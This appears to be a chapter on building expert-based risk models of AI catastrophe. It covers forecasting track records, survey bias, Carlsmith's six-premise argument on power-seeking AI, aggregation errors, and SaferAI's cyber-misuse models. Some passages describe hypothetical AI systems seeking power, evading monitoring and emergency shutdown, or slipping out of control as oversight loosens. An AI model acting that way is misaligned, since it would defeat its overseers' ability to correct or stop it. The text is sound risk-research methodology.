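Opinions on slowing AI down are equally hard to interpret. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Two researchers who both put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent could answer differently if one gives more weight to patients who would wait longer for new medicines. Christiano wants the leading companies to stop improving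 their training algorithms until their security is better. Constantin reports that Christiano admitted few people share this view. A colleague might accept Christiano's risk estimates but oppose the pause because it would leave too much power with the companies already in front.

Experts agree more widely that governments are unprepared. In 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts about AI and world politics in 2035. They agreed on this point but "disagreed on almost everything" else, according to *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. The Delphi experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments, which is a value judgment.

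### How the forecasts have fared

Granger Morgan would first ask whether anyone has predictive expertise on AI risk, and only then whose figure to use. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, but forecasts of AI progress can be checked, and most panels expected too little. Respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by around 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, respondents to the same question gave 2047.

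The 2022 tournament offers a more precise test. The Forecasting Research Institute had brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, and in September 2025 it published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These are the average probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened:

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
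| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried about AI, were further off. Each of the four results favours the experts by between two and four to one. Together they would favour the experts by about 65 to one if they were independent, but all four reflect the same general progress, so the combined evidence is much closer to that from a single result. The results also concern only capabilities, and a forecaster who underestimates how soon AI will win medals can still be right that people will control it.

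LEAP's experts have made the same kind of error. In the summer of 2025, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. With a constant yearly chance, a 60 per cent probability by the end of 2040 would imply only about 7 per cent for the first 14 months.

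Even a forecast for the end of the same year was nearly reached before the survey closed. METR measures the length of software task, in hours of human work, that an AI model can complete with 80 per cent success. The record was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave of the LEAP survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

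Panellists have changed their forecasts slightly in response to such results. Between the first and eighth waves, experts added 0.2 points to their forecast of AI's importance by 2040, on a ten-point scale, and superforecasters added 0.39. The median expert in the eighth wave still expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrived this century. LEAP defines this as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

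These errors are a reason to give more weight to the rapid-progress column of LEAP's catastrophe table, where the median risk by 2100 is five times that for slow progress. But they don't justify accepting the column's figures, which also depend on what companies and governments do. Morgan doubts that anyone can predict this well, and one episode supports him. LEAP's experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, because the company had already released them, but few of the experts can have expected a government to come so close to such a restriction so soon.

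One way round the problem is to specify the human decisions in the question, as Zickfeld and colleagues did when they told climate scientists what future forcing to assume. Christiano gives one estimate of the risk if developers go ahead at full speed and a lower one for the world as he expects it to be. A sceptic who disputes the first estimate disagrees with him about AI, while one who disputes only the second may just expect developers to act differently.

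### Who joins a panel, and who employs them

No single profession has all the relevant expertise. Machine-learning researchers understand how the systems work, but Field found that many of them don't know the main arguments about catastrophic risk. AI safety specialists know the arguments, but many chose their specialty because they were already worried. Superforecasters are good at predicting events over months or a few years, but that skill may not help them forecast the rest of the century, and their record on AI is poor. Economists and foreign-policy experts know more than any of these groups about how firms and governments behave.

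Recruitment can therefore determine the result. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration and also funds work on AI risk. Its staff and others in the effective altruism movement helped to find the concerned participants. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and named effective altruism as the source. His accusation doesn't refute anyone's argument, but it means that a panel recruited through that network could not represent AI researchers in general. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, most of them far outside that network, and concludes that most are not concerned about an existential threat. That survey dates from 2025, and Sandle's report of a majority for slowing or stopping dates from November 2026. The results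 might differ because opinion changed, because the questions were different or because different people answered.

Self-selection alone can produce a large difference. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are very worried about AI. If 30 per cent of the worried researchers and 10 per cent of the others reply to a survey about AI risk, the respondents will be 30 worried people and 90 others. A quarter of the respondents will then be very worried, compared with a tenth of the field.

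Employment can bias answers in either direction. People at AI companies profit from rapid development, which could lead them to play down its dangers, but they also benefit from the belief that their product is immensely powerful, which could lead them to overstate those dangers. In interviews with 25 AI researchers, academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more, because they see systems that outsiders don't, or they may have chosen to work there because they were already enthusiastic about AI.

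In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace it. The signatures show that many people inside these companies are concerned, not only outside critics, but they don't show what share of employees agree, because a petition doesn't record those who read it and declined to sign.

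Christiano and LeCun also have interests to declare. Christiano heads an alignment research organisation and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, although he said he was speaking as a private citizen. LeCun is building a new AI company, AMI Labs, and called warnings of extinction "the worst marketing campaign" imaginable for the industry. Excluding everyone with such interests would exclude most of the people who know the subject. It is more practical to record each expert's employer, funding and route onto the panel beside their answers, and then check whether the same two clusters appear within each group: academics, company staff and independent researchers.

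## Causal models of AI catastrophe built from expert judgement

Surveys and petitions show that AI experts disagree, but they don't contain the causal links that a reference model needs. A few researchers have written out the steps by which AI could cause a disaster and asked people for a probability at each step. They wanted to sharpen arguments, write better forecasting questions or help regulators set limits. None of them set out to score the public's beliefs, but their models are useful starting points for doing so.

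### A chain of six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divides the argument for fearing loss of control of AI into six premises. He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so the product of the six is the probability that all of them are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. Carlsmith reports their final medians, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

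| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best people at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands what power would do for it | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
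| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters are less worried overall than Carlsmith, but they give higher probabilities for the first three premises. The product of those three is 42 per cent for the superforecasters and 21 per cent for Carlsmith. The product of the last three is 0.5 per cent for the superforecasters and 25 per cent for Carlsmith. So the superforecasters think the dangerous conditions are twice as likely to arise, but about fifty times less likely to end in catastrophe if they do. Comparing only the overall estimates would suggest that the superforecasters were more sceptical of every premise.

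Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics. Someone who expects AI systems to create a good future might accept the first five premises but reject the sixth. A reference model could therefore end its chain of factual premises at humanity's loss of power and record separately how bad each expert thinks that loss would be. Carlsmith puts the probability of the loss at 5.4 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5 per cent.

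Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood, and choosing low or high values for every premise gave estimates from 1 to 40 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He also warns that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, which probably affects his judgement.

Open Philanthropy asked other specialists to review the report, and twelve agreed to make their comments public. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77 per cent (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Thorstad's estimate was so low largely because he gave the third premise a probability of 0.1 per cent.

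Several reviewers also wanted a different chain. Neel Nanda asked for a separate step for warning shots, smaller failures that alert people in time. Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the balance of power between well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems, and to the possibility of people voluntarily handing over power. David Wallace suspected that nobody will be able to build such capable systems without also learning how to shape their goals, which would make the third premise unlikely whenever the first is true. These disagreements are about the model's structure, so a table in which every reviewer fills in the same six entries doesn't show them.

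The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to include such disputes by mapping the contested hypotheses in one diagram. Coders could use this kind of map as their list of every claim that any expert holds, if it also records which experts accept each hypothesis.

### Two experts and two steps

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers gave the same overall estimate, 2 per cent, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought there was a 10 per cent chance that anyone would be able to build such systems by 2070, but a 95 per cent chance of a trillion dollars of damage if the first three premises were true. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team put those probabilities at 90 and 10 per cent.

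A simpler version shows how each method would combine such a pair. Suppose the first step is that a company deploys a power-seeking AI system by 2050, and the second is that nobody manages to stop it. Expert A gives the steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and expert B gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both experts therefore give the catastrophe a probability of 0.09.

| Method | First step | Second step | Catastrophe |
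|---|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Separate estimates for each expert | A 0.9, B 0.1 | A 0.1, B 0.9 | A 0.09, B 0.09 |
| Explicit range between the experts | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Tree with a branch for each theory | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09, whatever the weights |
| Side-by-side diagrams | one diagram each, with reasons | one diagram each, with reasons | 0.09 on both |

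Averaging the experts' estimates for each step gives a total risk nearly three times the one they agree on, for the same reason that pooling inputs gave misleading results in the earlier examples. The other methods give the correct total but differ in what else they show.

If the researcher prints separate estimates for the catastrophe alone, as Morgan's team did for climate sensitivity, A and B will look unanimous, so the researcher has to print their estimates for the steps too. If the researcher gives a range for each step instead, a reader may multiply the low ends together and the high ends together and conclude that the risk is between 0.01 and 0.81, which neither expert believes.

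A weighted tree would first branch on whether power-seeking AI is common but easy to stop, as A believes, or rare but very hard to stop, as B believes. The total risk is 0.09 under either theory, so the experts would have no reason to argue about the weights when estimating it. The weights do matter for choosing remedies. A rule that lowered the probability of the first step by 0.05 would reduce the risk to 0.085 under A's theory and 0.045 under B's. Better means of shutting AI down, if they lowered the probability of the second step by 0.05, would reduce it to 0.045 under A's theory and 0.085 under B's.

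Side-by-side diagrams would also show the experts' reasons. Expert A might draw monitoring and emergency shutdown between the two steps, while Expert B might leave them out, believing the system would evade them. A lay person who says "It'll turn on us, but we'll just switch it off" agrees with A, but if the researcher scored her against the averages, she would seem far too worried about the first step and far too relaxed about the second.

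The actual reviewers' numbers show the same distortion. Multiplying each reviewer's probabilities for the first five premises gives 1.7 per cent for Wallace and 3.2 per cent for the engineer. Averaging the two reviewers' probabilities for each premise before multiplying gives 7.7 per cent, more than double the higher of the two results.

Averaging each step can also make the total too low. Suppose an optimist gives both steps 0.1 and a pessimist gives both 0.9. Their own totals are 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.41. But each step again averages 0.5, so the product is again 0.25. A reader who saw only the step averages couldn't tell whether the experts agreed about the risk or differed by a factor of 81. Disagreement like that in the second example may partly explain why the superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 per cent when their median overall estimate was 1 per cent.

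### Whether multiplying steps understates the risk

Soares and another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected to the method itself because of a problem critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses three versions of it.

When people estimate the chance of a later step, they may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If five steps each have a 50 per cent chance and are unrelated, the chance of all five is about 3 per cent. If all five depend on the same thing, such as how capable AI becomes, it could be as high as 50 per cent. Someone who gives each step 50 per cent without considering what the steps have in common will badly underestimate the chance of all five.

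People may also avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 99 per cent chance, all ten will happen about 90 per cent of the time. A forecaster who never gives any step more than 90 per cent would put the chance of all ten at no more than about 35 per cent, and splitting the argument into more steps would lower that figure further.

Finally, the catastrophe may come about by a route that the chain leaves out. If three independent routes each had a 5 per cent chance, the total risk would be about 14 per cent, and a chain that followed only one of them would miss most of it.

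Carlsmith accepts the last point. He describes the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his premises. He leaves out other dangers, such as AI that gives too much power to the wrong people. He answers the first two points in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he argues that leaving a claim whole is also risky because it can hide how many separate things have to be true. Someone who says "20 per cent" without breaking the claim down may not have noticed that it depends on all six premises.

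Carlsmith also tried the argument with three premises instead of six, and with each premise turned into a reason for optimism. The answer was always about 5 per cent. This is weak evidence, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent. It also doesn't fully answer the objection. Soares thinks we should list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive, whereas Carlsmith's optimistic version only negates his original premises one by one. But a list like Soares's would have the opposite bias. If ten things must go right and a cautious forecaster gives each of them 90 per cent, the estimated chance of survival is 35 per cent, however safe the world really is.

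The gap between the product of a person's answers and their direct estimate varies. Eli Lifland's answers multiply to 30 per cent, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way at 35 to 40 per cent. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. Direct estimates aren't necessarily better than products, so a researcher should collect and publish both.

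*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, which suggested that many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds on risk because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can still help compare remedies, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. It is also a poor standard for judging worried members of the public, because someone whose estimate is higher than the product of an expert's chain of probabilities may be thinking of a route to catastrophe that the chain leaves out.

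### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Criminals already use AI, so researchers who study misuse have more to work with. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models for the organisation SaferAI, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors to get the expected damage in a year:

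damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

In an invented example, 100 gangs that each make 20 attempts, succeed 5 per cent of the time and do $1 million of damage per success would cost their victims $100 million. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the total would grow about fivefold (1.5⁴), to about $506 million.

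The chance of success is itself a chain. Its steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used framework that sorts hackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and stealing data. The attacker has to succeed at every tactic in the model. Where either of two techniques would do, and they are independent, the chance of success at that step is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

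If either of two techniques can complete a step, and they work 30 and 40 per cent of the time, the step therefore succeeds 58 per cent of the time. This partly answers the complaint about missing routes, but the models include alternatives only within a step, not for the attack as a whole.

The team first estimated the damage without AI from incident reports and case studies, and a specialist checked each model. It then invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change the factors, and nine accepted. They considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For each factor, they imagined AI systems of increasing ability, defined by the hardest task the system could complete on a test of hacking skill. Each expert could have to make 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, giving their estimates in two rounds with an online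 discussion in between.

The experts disagreed much more about how many attackers there would be, or how much damage they would do, than about the probability of success at each step, and this difference was larger for more capable AI. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

Murray and colleagues avoid the error in the two-step example by using one expert's estimates at a time. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. With experts A and B from the example, it would get 0.09 every time. The final curve still doesn't show which expert thinks what, but the team hopes that detailed published estimates will let experts find exactly where they disagree.

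For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the human experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five specialists, so only one of the nine models contains real experts' views on what AI adds. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. Their estimates of amounts were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human experts' increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, which is a serious drawback because users of a reference model need to know how divided the field is.

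In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The two decreases, for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, seem to be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even when they expected little change. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They also acknowledge that the defenders in their models don't react to AI, that each step either succeeds or fails completely, and that rare but enormous losses need separate treatment.

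*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses a Bayesian network, an influence diagram with probabilities attached, and fills the nodes with experts' plausible ranges instead of single scores. The network can include the defenders' precautions as nodes. But Jackson and colleagues point out that it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other, because it has no loops. They add that most current models treat the factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Jackson's co-authors include several people from SaferAI, so they are partly criticizing their own work.

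### Where the experts can share a diagram

The nine ransomware experts could work on one diagram because the field already had a common description of how attacks proceed. SaferAI chose the steps, so the experts might not have drawn the same diagram themselves. Murray and colleagues worry that reviewers who see a finished model will stay close to it. They suggest asking several experts to build models separately and then looking for a consensus, which would better test whether experts share the structure.

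Biological attacks are harder to model than cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that specialists have no equivalent of the databases that record decades of software flaws and break-ins, and have to reason about attacks that nobody has carried out. The panel needs people who understand biological weapons, people who defend against them, and people who can interpret tests of AI systems. Recording how they disagree is especially important.

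Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered applying SaferAI's method to loss of control over AI agents that write code inside the companies that make them, and concluded that it fails at every stage. No established framework divides loss of control into measurable steps, no loss-of-control catastrophe has happened, and tests of what AI systems are inclined to do are too immature to supply the numbers the method needs.

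Researchers don't agree on what the term means either. Some use it only for a permanent loss of human oversight, others include temporary departures from intended behaviour, and others treat it as a matter of degree. Two experts' probabilities may therefore refer to different events.

The usual diagrams of accidents also start with something going wrong, such as a broken valve. But people might lose control of AI while every part appears to work. Employees could come to trust the agents' code and check it less carefully, while the company's rules gradually loosen and its monitoring covers less of what the agents do. A tree that starts with a single failure cannot represent this. Carlucci and colleagues prefer methods that map who controls what and how information gets back to those in control, but they expect different analysts to draw different maps from the same sources.

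Carlsmith was able to write down the steps to loss of control on his own, but his reviewers' comments show how hard it is to get others to accept them. An expert such as LeCun could answer all six of Carlsmith's questions, presumably giving a very low probability for at least one. But his answers would leave out the badly built sandboxes that he blames for accidents, so a diagram of his view would need different nodes.

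Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models, partly because different decisions need different ones. The paper suggests comparing the models' outputs and perhaps averaging them, as weather forecasters do when they weight each model by its past accuracy. But no model of an AI catastrophe has a record of checked forecasts from which to set weights, and Jackson and colleagues admit that waiting for one would defeat the purpose. Until researchers have some other basis for the weights, an average would mostly reflect which models people had chosen to build.

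### Events that would change an expert's mind

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to connect long-term fears with events that people can check sooner. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000. They then asked which events, with at least a 10 per cent chance, would greatly change that estimate. An event could follow from an earlier one, so the answers formed a branching tree.

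The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions with deadlines. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have tried to disable or destroy an AI system costing over $5 million because the system sought power, for example by hacking or manipulating people. Another is whether, by 2030, AI systems will have shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life in some country, for instance by keeping at least 5 per cent of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

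Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of extinction risk. The team scored each question by how much its answer was expected to change that view, so a question about a shocking event that nobody expects scores low. The best question, about an AI disaster with many deaths and an ineffective response, scored 6.3 per cent of the maximum, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites. Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

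As in the adversarial collaboration, the two groups seemed to want different evidence. Both found concrete harms informative, but the experts gave more weight to whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. This is only suggestive because there were so few participants. The experts were all very concerned and the superforecasters relatively sceptical, so the study can't show whether the difference comes from their training or from their opinions.

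McCaslin and colleagues also drew summary trees for each group, which a researcher should use with care. Different experts had answered different questions, so the team took the experts' average probability of extinction, 17 per cent, and adjusted it by the average change for each event. The result may not match any one expert's beliefs. The arrows often stand for evidence rather than causes. For example, a forecaster who sees a company destroy an AI system that sought power learns that such systems exist, even though destroying it doesn't bring extinction closer. Influence diagrams allow arrows of this kind, but a lay reader would probably take them for causes.

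### Dates and a rule for revision

Dated events are valuable because a model of AI risk goes out of date quickly. Suppose the first step in the two-step example happens, and a company deploys an AI system that seeks power. A's probability of catastrophe rises only from 0.09 to 0.1, while B's rises from 0.09 to 0.9. The two experts had agreed about the overall risk, but they now disagree about it as much as they once did about each step. A researcher who had recorded only their overall probabilities would not have predicted this.

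The researcher also has to decide what becomes of any pooled figure:

| Rule after the first step has happened | Pooled probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Keep equal weights | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50 |
| Weight each expert by the probability they had given to the first step | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 |

The second rule is the one that Marvel and Webb propose for climate scientists, and it follows from Bayes' theorem if A and B started with equal weights. But correctly predicting what companies will deploy is arguably little evidence of being right about whether anyone can stop it. Both rules are defensible, and their answers differ almost threefold, so the researcher should choose one before the event to avoid picking whichever gives the more welcome answer. Interviewing both experts again would be better still, since the event surprised B, who may want to reconsider the second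 step too.

The probability of an event by a fixed deadline changes as time passes, even if nothing dramatic happens. A 5 per cent risk between 2021 and 2070, spread evenly over the years, falls to 4 per cent if the first ten years pass safely. Carlsmith's estimate rose instead, at least doubling in about a year, although his six premises stayed the same. A survey that compares lay people's answers in 2026 with his original 5 per cent would use a figure he gave up long ago.

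SaferAI's models are easier to update because they take AI's ability as an input. The team's October 2025 run assumed an AI system that could complete 55 per cent of the tasks on one hacking test, Cybench, and 12.5 per cent on the other, BountyBench. As AI improves, an analyst can enter a higher level and use the estimates the experts have already given for it. These levels go up to an AI system that can do every task on both tests. The tests can't distinguish between systems better than that, so the experts would need new questions.

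The steps in an attack also change. Murray and colleagues report that the ransomware gang Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. A model that requires successful encryption would count some of the gang's successful attacks as failures, and adjusting the probabilities would not fix that. Estimates of damage without AI will also become harder to update, because soon hardly any attackers will be working without it. A reference model therefore needs to state the month of the interviews, the level of AI the experts had in mind and the deadline for the outcome. It also needs to list the events that would send the researcher back to the experts to check the causal links as well as the numbers.
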